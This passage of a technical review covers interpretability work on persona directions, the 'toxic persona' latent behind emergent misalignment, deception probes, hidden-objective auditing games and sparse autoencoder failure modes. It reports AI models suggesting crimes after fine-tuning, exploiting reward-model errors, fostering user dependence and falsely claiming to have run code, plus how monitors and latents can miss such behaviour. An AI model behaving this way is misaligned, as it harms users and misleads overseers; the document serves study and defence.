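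For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over all answer tokens, keeping full and partial role-play separate. They then ran centred PCA on the resulting role vectors. They computed the role vectors in a similar way to persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 to monitor and steer traits such as sycophancy.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
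|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components needed for 70% of the variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Roles at one end of the first component | bohemian, trickster, bard | bohemian, wanderer, trickster | ghost, hermit, wraith |
| Roles at the other end | engineer, analyst, researcher | evaluator, examiner, reviewer | interpreter, tutor, evaluator |

The first component separates fantastical or wayward characters from those that do the kind of work an assistant does. It orders the roles in nearly the same way in all three models, with a correlation above 0.92 for every pair. The later components are less similar across models, and on the third the correlation between Qwen and Llama is only 0.56.

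The PCA used only the role vectors, so the model's default answers provide a separate check. With each component scaled so that its two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the average default answer was only 0.03 from one end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of the other components in the top ten. The first component therefore seems to measure how close a role is to the default Assistant.

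These results describe variation between roles, which is only part of the variation in ordinary text. On 18,777 Assistant responses from a chat dataset, the persona components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the activation variance, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. The first component alone can't explain more than this, so PCA on ordinary conversations might not have ranked it first.

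Having found the pattern with PCA, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis itself as a difference of means:

v = mean(default answers) − mean(role vectors for full role-play)

The difference-of-means direction had a cosine similarity with the first principal component above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. Two random directions in spaces this large would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A cosine of 0.71 means that only half the squared length of one direction lies along the other. Steering along either direction had similar effects in most tests, but PCA was less dependable. In Llama 3.1 70B, the default answers didn't fall at either end of the first component, and steering along it had ambiguous effects. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means for other models.

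To test whether steering could change a model's character, they gave the models 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as debugger and economist, and asked questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, Qwen in the debugger role gave its real name and developer. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering further produced mystical or theatrical prose in Llama and Gemma. When the models adopted new characters, Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma tended to take on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both equally. Moving along the axis takes a model out of its default character, but other factors determine which character it adopts instead.

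The axis also affects models without chat training. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as the models completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions in which the speaker was a therapist or consultant, and fewer in which the speaker had a religious purpose. This suggests that chat training built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters that the models had already learned to imitate.

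### Capping instead of steering

Lu and colleagues also tried activation capping, which sets a minimum projection τ. For v scaled to length 1,

h′ = h + max(τ − v·h, 0) v

If τ is 5, an activation with a projection of 3 moves up by 2, while one with a projection of 7 doesn't change. They set τ close to the average projection of default Assistant answers and applied the cap at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

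Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a character likely to go along with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, they chose the layers and τ using these same tests, so the trade-off between reducing harmful replies and preserving performance may be somewhat worse on new ones. Capping along the first principal component reduced harmful replies less, which suggests that the remaining difference between the two directions matters.

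The axis is a weaker detector of harm. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code, but drifted away during therapy-like exchanges and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection onto the axis, so the axis may partly measure topic or tone. A more direct test used 2,750 opening exchanges in various roles, each followed by harmful questions. The projection in the first exchange correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, which means it explained about 15% to 27% of the variance. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

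Some case studies offer evidence on whether models use the direction without steering. In one, a simulated user became increasingly isolated, and Qwen drifted away from the Assistant end of the direction and promised to be with the user forever. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen recommended contact with other people instead. Since capping limited a drift that had arisen without steering, this is some evidence that the drift contributed to the behaviour, but it comes from only a few conversations.

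### The "toxic persona" latent

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) showed that training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance has the same effect. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of wrong advice about cars suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

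To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. Their contrast was between two models given the same prompts. For each latent j, Wang and colleagues computed

Δⱼ = mean(zⱼ after fine-tuning) − mean(zⱼ before fine-tuning)

on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment. They averaged the result over nine misaligned models, eight trained on bad advice and one on insecure code, and ranked the latents by how much their activations had increased.

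They then used steering to test which of these latents affected behaviour. They added the decoder direction of each of the top 1,000 to the original GPT-4o at the same strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they chose the highest strength that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent. They ended up with ten latents from the original set of about 2.1 million.

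| Latent | Rank by increase on the 44 prompts | Rank by increase on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic fictional characters | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
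| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

None of the nine latents whose activations rose most were among the final ten. Ranking latents by this increase narrowed 2.1 million candidates to 1,000, but steering was needed to identify which of those affected the model's behaviour.

The toxic persona latent had the largest effect. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its decoder direction to the original GPT-4o made the model reply like a comically evil villain. For example, when offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the same direction from models fine-tuned on different subjects suppressed their misalignment.

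This is strong evidence that steering the latent can control misalignment. The subtraction is also some evidence that the fine-tuned models use the latent, because their misalignment arose without steering. But Wang and colleagues subtracted the same amount at every token, which could push activations well below their level before fine-tuning. A stricter test would return the latent to its original values and check whether the misalignment disappeared. The limit on incoherence is only weak evidence that steering changes little else, since a coherent reply can still be less accurate or useful.

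No single latent explains all of the misaligned models' behaviour. Raising the toxic persona latent produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, while raising the latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. The fine-tuned models showed different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effect of any one latent. When Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on good health advice, its misalignment fell to 0.5%, but the toxic persona latent remained above its original level.

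### Why would bad car advice make a model evil?

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its training text, including bad ones. Bad characters are more likely than others to give terrible advice about cars, so fine-tuning on such advice makes the model imitate them more, including their other habits.

If the toxic persona latent helps the model predict bad advice, raising it should reduce the error that fine-tuning is designed to minimise. Wang and colleagues tested this by steering the original model with the latent and measuring that error on each dataset. The error fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost every good-advice one. Raising the latent is therefore one way to fit the bad data, so training might favour it, but the test does not show that training actually fitted the data this way.

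Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, take emergent misalignment and persona vectors as evidence that directions in activation space organise a model's dispositions into coherent characters. The steering results fit this view, but also fit the more modest view that some latents represent styles of speech, and that text in a villain's style tends to express villainous opinions. Several of the ten latents are for sarcasm and fiction, which are easier to describe as styles than as characters.

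The toxic persona latent also works as a detector. Its average increase in activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, although Wang and colleagues had used some of those models to select it. In a better test, using prompts that played no part in the selection, the latent's highest activation distinguished instructions to adopt a transgressive character from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96.

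The latent may also give early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while misalignment first appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But the models trained on 5% bad data scored zero on the misalignment test, so the latent may have been responding to the bad data rather than predicting bad behaviour. Anyone using it as an alarm would have to decide whether to count those cases as successes or false positives.

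The last column of the table shows what an auditor might have found without knowing which behaviour to look for. When the latents were ranked using only examples from the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents were all in the top 100. An auditor reading their top passages could have noticed something odd, but would still have needed suitable prompts to test what the latents did. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the change they were looking for was likely to be among the largest.

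### Do personas make better detectors?

A probe often works well on the dataset it was trained on and badly on another, because it has learned the first dataset's topics or format. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried to prevent this by restricting probes to directions that separate personas. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.2 3B.

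For deception, Mahadik and Skapars wrote instructions for eight deceptive personas (such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator), seven honest ones (such as a fact checker and a whistleblower) and a default assistant. Each persona answered ten questions under two versions of its instructions. They averaged the layer-14 activations over each persona's answers and ran centred PCA on the 16 averages. They did the same for sycophancy, with five sycophantic personas, five blunt or critical ones and a default.

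In both cases, the first component cleanly separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones. Although PCA received no labels, the researchers had made this separation more likely by choosing two opposed groups and averaging out much of the other variation.

The more interesting test is whether these components help on other data. Mahadik and Skapars projected each activation h onto the first three components, u₁, u₂ and u₃, and trained a logistic regression on the three numbers. Apart from a constant, its score is

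c₁(u₁·h) + c₂(u₂·h) + c₃(u₃·h)

which is the projection of h onto c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + c₃u₃. The result is still an ordinary linear probe, but its reading direction has to lie in the space of the three persona components. Any nuisance perpendicular to that space can't affect the score. Without the restriction, a probe on this model has 3,072 weights to fit and, in these datasets, at most 599 training examples, so it can easily learn accidental patterns.

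The researchers trained probes on each of five deception datasets and tested them on the others, then did the same with five sycophancy datasets. Restricting the probes to the persona components improved most transfers between datasets, especially where ordinary probes did badly. It sometimes reduced accuracy when training and test examples came from the same dataset, possibly because it removes most of the directions a probe can use to cancel noise. Cancelling noise this way helps within a dataset but may fail when the noise changes.

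Sycophancy was less uniform than deception. Its datasets fell into two clusters. Ordinary probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, and the persona components improved transfer between clusters. "Sycophancy" may therefore cover at least two behaviours that activations represent differently, which matters when building one direction for both.

Mahadik and Skapars also combined the deceptive and sycophantic personas into one set of components. They compared it with random subspaces and with principal components of the datasets themselves, because reducing the number of inputs can help on its own. With the combined set, many probes transferred better between the two behaviours, again mostly where ordinary probes had done badly.

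These results support only the claim that the probes can detect deception. The activations are averages over finished replies, so the probes recognise deception after it has happened instead of predicting it, and the experiments involved no steering or ablation. The individual sycophancy scores are also imprecise. The smallest test set has 22 examples, 11 of each kind, so a true AUROC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.11. The largest sycophancy test set has 40 examples, which would still give a standard error of about 0.08. The general pattern across datasets is therefore more reliable than any one comparison. Repeating the experiments with Llama 3 8B gave broadly similar results.

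### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

An auditor may not know which behaviour to look for. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that Anthropic's researchers set up to practise for this. One team secretly trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even when it knew the ratings were flawed. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. The team first taught the model about certain errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that the training had not rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than just a list of tricks.

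Four other teams then investigated the model, and three discovered the objective. Their tools included SAE latents, analysis of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The interpretability work showed that the model's representation of the AI assistant had come to include information about reward models' preferences. This is evidence that latents can help an investigator find the right hypothesis. Because the teams combined several tools, their success doesn't show that latents would have been enough on their own, or that the latents they used controlled the behaviour.

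Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a similar model so that others could test auditing methods. A smaller follow-up to the original game, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, compared replies in which an open model trained to deceive either hid or admitted something. Forty-three latents still differed between the two kinds of reply after a strict correction for multiple testing. The difference also appeared in another release of the data when the analysis used only the assistant's replies, but it disappeared when the analysis averaged over whole conversations. Some of the latents reflected patterns of language already present before the deceptive training, so a latent that separates concealment from confession may be responding to phrasing.

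Anthropic has since used SAE latents to audit models before release. In February 2026, it listed them among the practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, it combined them with emotion vectors, which are directions for emotions based on work by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026). *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that audit, describes an SAE about two thirds of the way through the model, with latents labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The auditors used gradients to estimate which latents affected the output. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, they also looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested without saying so, and studied what happened when they suppressed those representations, which tests whether the representations control the model's behaviour.

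By September, the main tool for this purpose had changed to the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports two examples. In one test, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody in the conversation mentioned evaluation, but the autoencoder described it as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". In another test, the model claimed to have run two versions of a game-playing program against each other, and the autoencoder described the experiment as the model's invention. The second example is easier to verify because the model could not run code.

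The auditors mostly chose transcripts that their monitoring had already flagged and took the activations from an early version of the model, so these examples don't show how often the released model recognises a test. They also support only detection, because a written description doesn't provide a direction to add or ablate. An auditor who wants to know whether the model's awareness of a test changes its behaviour still has to find such a direction.

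## Do sparse autoencoders recover the features a model uses?

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) always produces a dictionary of directions, even if the model represents nothing along most of them. A latent labelled "toxic persona" could be a feature of the model, or just a direction that helps reconstruct its activations. Sparsity, which is meant to favour the model's own features, often fails to do so because an SAE can sometimes become sparser by mixing features, and because many different dictionaries can reconstruct the data about equally well.

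### Absorption: general latents with gaps

Absorption can occur whenever one feature implies another, as with commas and punctuation. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Let g be the direction of the general feature ("starts with S") and s the direction of the specific one ("short"). Suppose g and s are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature is either absent or present with strength 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each feature would need both latents to represent "short", for a total activation of 2.

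Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that there is a cheaper solution. For any δ between 0 and 1, let the two latents have these directions:

| | Reading direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | g − δs | g |
| Specific latent | s | s + δg |

On other words that start with S, only the general latent is active, and the reconstruction is g, as it should be. On "short", the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

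(1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s

This reconstruction is also perfect, but the total activation has fallen from 2 to 2 − δ. The L1 penalty therefore pushes δ up to 1, where the general latent is inactive on "short" and the specific latent has absorbed the general latent's direction. The proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer than 1. If its length is held at 1, as in most training, the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. TopK has no L1 penalty, but absorption still frees one of its k active latents to represent something else.

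Chanin and colleagues found a case of this in Gemma 2 2B. In a public SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent seemed to represent words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The decoder direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for the initial S, about a fifth of the general latent's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. When the researchers asked the model for the word's first letter, ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the probe direction from that latent, ablating it had no significant effect, so the model was using the S information that the latent carried.

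"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, with more in wider and sparser SAEs. Its measure probably underestimates the problem because it counts only cases where a single latent takes over completely. Absorption can also be partial. In a synthetic test where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent stayed active when both features were present, but its activation was 0.67 instead of 1.

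In the algebra above, absorption damages the general latent's reading direction but leaves its decoder direction equal to g. A sycophancy latent could therefore steer well but miss whole categories of sycophancy, such as praise for bad poems, if a more specific latent had absorbed them. An inactive latent is weak evidence that a behaviour is absent, and clamping the latent to zero won't remove the behaviour from the cases it misses. To find these gaps, one can train an ordinary probe for the behaviour and look at the examples that the probe catches but the latent doesn't.

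### Splitting: does the right width exist?

Widening an SAE can also replace a general latent with several specific ones, which researchers call splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that became three latents in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Splitting is less harmful than absorption because the new latents together cover the old one's cases. But someone ranking latents by how well they track a behaviour may find that no single latent scores highly.

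A wide SAE may also combine unrelated features into a single latent. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent every coloured shape by activating two of them, one for the colour and one for the shape. With nine, it can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent and activate only one. This is sparser and just as accurate, but no latent represents blue on its own.

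To test what changes with an SAE's width, Leask and colleagues moved latents between two SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, one with 768 latents and the other with 1,536. In the larger SAE, 657 latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one, because their decoder directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction there. One of these latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE mostly improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

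They also tested whether the latents of wide SAEs are combinations of simpler ones by training a second, smaller SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. A latent for Albert Einstein split into pieces for scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's pieces, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. But the pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the latents are not just sums of simpler ones.

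Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of indivisible units, and recommend trying several widths for each task. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they prove that if a model builds its representations from a fixed set of sparse features, wider SAEs should recover more of them, starting with the most common. Many latents in a small SAE should therefore reappear in every larger one.

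Their experiments support this prediction. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. Some general latents disappeared as width increased and then returned. The SAEs recovered a feature for words beginning with "a" less well at medium widths, as splitting would predict, but improved again at large ones. This dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest.

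That last result may explain part of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues increased the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as they widened their SAEs. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the width increased 128-fold while the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44, which strongly favoured combining features in the wider SAEs. The two groups also disagree about which latents are basic. Leask and colleagues explain the latents of large SAEs as combinations of those in small ones, whereas Peng and colleagues do the reverse. In their example, one latent in a small SAE responds to both mathematical transformations and the Transformers films, and a large SAE has a separate latent for each. Both descriptions are mathematically possible, so decomposition alone can't show which set the model uses. Peng and colleagues' results also come from models that don't generate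 text, and may not carry over to the residual stream of a chatbot.

### Hedging: too few latents for the features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that if an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, and the features are correlated, its latents mix them. They call this hedging. The reconstruction error causes hedging, whereas the pressure for sparsity causes absorption.

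The general and specific features above can illustrate it. Suppose that s is present in 20% of the cases where g is present, and that the SAE has only one latent and no offsets. For one latent, the smallest reconstruction error comes from the direction with the largest average squared projection. Per occurrence of g, the average squared projection onto a direction with coordinates (x, y) along g and s is

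0.8x² + 0.2(x + y)²

For directions of length 1, this is largest at an angle of 13° from g towards s. The latent will therefore respond a little to s as well, and adding its decoder direction will introduce some of s. PCA blends directions in the same way, and this calculation is uncentred PCA. Similarly, a latent for giving in to the user might contain some apologising because the two often occur together.

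Hedging gets worse as an SAE gets narrower, while absorption gets worse as it gets wider, so changing the width can't fix both. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small groups of latents to reconstruct each activation on their own, have the same conflict. If the first group contains only the general latent, leaving it inactive on "short" raises that group's squared error from 1 to 2, so nesting discourages absorption. But the first group is itself a very narrow SAE, so the nested loss pulls the general latent's direction towards s. *Feature Hedging* proposes a modified Matryoshka SAE based on this analysis. It also suggests that hedging may be a major reason why SAEs do worse than methods that use labels.

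### Would another training run find the same latents?

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting points can lead to different dictionaries. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same Llama 3 8B activations with different random seeds. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that only about 30% of the latents were shared between their runs. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs at similar sparsity.

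A latent that appears in only one run may still match a real feature, because if a model has more features than the SAE has latents, two runs may each find a different subset. But a researcher who labels one latent "deception" and builds a monitor on it should check whether the latent reappears with another seed. The same paper describes a 2026 result by Gerasimov and colleagues that the subspaces spanned by latents are largely reproducible even when the individual latents aren't. If so, a combination of several latents may be a more stable behavioural direction than any one of them.

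Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, trace some of the instability to a freedom that ordinary training leaves open. Suppose a latent has reading direction w and decoder direction v, and the activation is just av. Ignoring offsets, the encoder returns a(w·v), which is the right value only if w·v = 1. In ordinary SAEs, this product is close to 1 for many latents and close to 0 for many others. Latents with a higher product also tend to have better matches in other runs (r = 0.65) and, less strongly, higher interpretability scores (r = 0.32). Brzozowski and Chung force it to equal 1 by computing the reading direction from a freely trained vector A:

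w = A + v(1 − A·v)/‖v‖²

Taking the dot product with v gives A·v + 1 − A·v = 1. In standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20% of the latents were dead. The constraint cut this to almost zero, improved reconstruction, and made dictionaries from different seeds more alike. The tests covered only Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, the constraint helped separate a concept from a misleading correlate only when more than about 110 latents were active.

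Aligned training doesn't rule out absorption. In the absorbed solution above, the general latent has (g − δs)·g = 1 and the specific one has s·(s + δg) = 1, so both satisfy the constraint for every δ. Training runs could therefore produce more consistent dictionaries that all have the same gaps.

Changing the training text should be a harder test than changing the seed. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, including one drawn from Wikipedia datasets and one that excluded them. Depending on the pair of collections, 26% to 59% of SAE directions matched. For principal components, at most 15% matched, and the median was 1%. Latents that were common in both collections were more likely to match. SAE directions are evidently less tied to one dataset than principal components are, but many still depended on the text.

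### Massive activations

The extremely large activations that can dominate PCA also affect SAEs. They lie mostly along one direction, the first principal component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that TopK training handles this direction badly because it limits the number of active latents but not the size of their activations. Suppose an activation has a component of 10 along axis 1. One latent pointing along that axis could reconstruct it with an activation of 10. Two latents with decoder directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) could also reconstruct it, with activations of 8.33 each, because their contributions along axis 2 cancel. If the TopK limit leaves room for the second latent, training favours neither solution, so different seeds lead to different ones.

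The second solution also makes the latents look more important than they are. Removing the first of the pair leaves (5, −6.67), which halves the intended component and adds a large one along axis 2, where there was none. This may badly damage the model's predictions, so someone measuring importance by ablation would conclude that the latent represents something vital. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents by this measure had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. For the top latents in four models, removing only the part outside the first principal component did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent, which fits the idea that ablation breaks a cancellation.

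Massive activations also inflate reconstruction scores. SAEs trained on Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along the first principal component. They failed to explain 33% of the variance along the other components, where behaviours are likely to be.

Three changes reduce the problem. The first is an L1 penalty, which favours the single aligned latent because 10 is less than 8.33 + 8.33. Adding one to TopK training in GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents found in other runs from 6% to 95%, with hardly any effect on sparsity or reconstruction. The second is to remove the first component before training and add it back to the output. In affected models, this raised the share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% and reduced the error on the remaining variance. For an existing SAE, it's enough to exclude from the ranking any latent whose decoder direction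 has an absolute cosine of 0.1 or more with the first component. Of the 50 most important latents that remained, 77.5% to 96% had matches in other runs.

These repairs mostly change which latents look important. Even after the first component was removed, only 44% to 68% of the whole dictionary reappeared in another run. The problem varies between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, excluding the first token of each text cut the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen2.5 7B the first component still accounted for 99.7%. The two Gemma 2 models had highly reproducible top latents before any repair.

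### Synthetic data with known features

All these tests are indirect because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues therefore began with artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four versions of SAE with the correct settings (3,200 latents, about 20 active at a time) and checked how closely each true direction matched its nearest decoder direction.

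When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder direction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it fixes the number of active latents per activation, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

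In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, while all four explained about 71% of the variance. The recovered features were mostly the most common ones. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, since the frequencies range from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of the data while missing most of the features. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' theory that SAEs recover common features first. Both results suggest that an SAE trained on general text may miss features for rare behaviours, such as deliberate deception.

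The artificial problem is unusually hard in one respect, because its features interfere with each other more in 100 dimensions than they would in the thousands of dimensions of a real model. Random directions in 100 dimensions have cosines of around 0.1, so 20 active features typically produce a projection of 0.4 or 0.5 onto an inactive one. Of the nearly 3,200 inactive features, roughly 50 will have projections as large as a typical active feature's purely by chance. The task was still possible, since TopK succeeded when the features had equal frequencies. The problem was also easier in that the artificial features were independent, which avoids absorption and hedging.

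### Partly random autoencoders on a real model

Korznikov and colleagues then asked how much of an SAE's success on real activations depends on what it learns. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions. The first had decoder directions fixed at random values, and the second had reading directions fixed in the same way. In the third, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

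The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with 500 million tokens of web text. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents. Probing measures how accurately a single latent can classify text. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering other facts about it.

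| | Fully trained | Decoder kept near its random start | Fixed random decoder | Fixed random reading directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The best partly random version scored within 0.03 of the trained SAE on probing and slightly higher on causal editing. On interpretability, measured by how well a language model's descriptions of latents predicted their activations, the partly random version scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. Latents from the partly random SAEs responded to recognisable subjects, such as deadlines, measurements and words for kindness.

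High scores on these tests therefore don't show that an SAE has found the model's features. With 73,728 latents, some will track almost any concept by chance, and a test that picks the best latent for each concept will find them. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that SAEs also produce features from transformers with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, but it still computes similar activations for similar text, so a latent with a sensible label may describe a pattern in the text rather than something the model has learned.

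The comparison is less damaging to SAEs than the headline scores suggest, because no single partly random version did well on everything. The version that matched ordinary SAEs on causal editing had a decoder that could move quite far from its starting point. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. Random directions in a model of this size have cosines of around 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 would represent a great deal of learning. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of containing any given feature direction with a cosine of 0.8, but this doesn't rule out a useful partial match. With a completely fixed decoder, the causal editing score fell to 0.55. Even that decoder held some information about the model, since the researchers drew its directions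 from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

The full results also favour trained SAEs more than the word "match" implies. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. At the later Gemma layer, the best partly random JumpReLU SAE scored 0.74 on probing, compared with 0.81 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present the study as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against SAEs. For a particular behaviour, it is useful to compare the best latent in a trained SAE with the best in a partly random SAE of the same size. If the two detect or control the behaviour equally well, there is little reason to call the trained latent a feature of the model.

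### Why a steering vector shouldn't go through the encoder

Even if an SAE had found every true feature, its encoder could compute the wrong latent activations for inputs unlike its training data. This matters because an obvious way to interpret a steering vector, such as a difference of means, is to pass it through the encoder and see which latents activate. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that the resulting list of latents can be almost meaningless.

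One experiment used a public SAE to decompose a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The vector was a difference of means from 340 pairs of prompts in Gemma 2 2B. When a vector of zeros was passed through the same SAE, four of the five most active latents were the same as for the steering vector. The top latent had an activation of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zero vector, so nearly all of its activation was unrelated to corrigibility.

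The cause is the encoder's offset. For a latent with reading direction w and total offset c, the value before ReLU is

w·h + c = w·(h − μ) + (w·μ + c)

where μ is the average activation. During training, c adjusts to cancel most of w·μ, because μ is present in every activation. But a steering vector d is a difference between activations, so μ has already dropped out of it. The encoder computes w·d + c, and a large positive c can activate the latent on its own. Making the steering vector as long as an ordinary activation doesn't help, since that doesn't put μ back.

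A second problem would remain even without the offset. A steering vector may need to reduce some features as well as increase others, but ReLU doesn't allow negative activations. Of the latents active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. The steering vector should have negative coefficients for these latents, but the encoder gives them zero activation.

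The encoder's output for a steering vector can also be misleading. In one case, a latent was strongly active on prompts without corrigibility and inactive on prompts with it. A second latent was rarely active on either, but pointed in nearly the opposite direction to the first (cosine −0.82). Because the steering vector pointed away from the first latent, it had a large positive projection on the second. Someone reading the output would conclude that steering adds the second feature, when it's more natural to say that steering removes the first.

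Mayne and colleagues think these problems may explain why earlier researchers found irrelevant latents in such decompositions, and why vectors rebuilt from the latents often steered badly. They suggest encoding the activations with and without the behaviour separately, then subtracting the latent activations, which is how the differences Δⱼ are computed. Each input to the encoder is then an ordinary activation, and the differences can be negative, but each pair now involves two reconstruction errors. To check that the decomposition is faithful, one can add up the decoder directions, each multiplied by its Δⱼ, and test whether the resulting vector steers the model as the original vector does.

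## Do activations predict which latents change behaviour?

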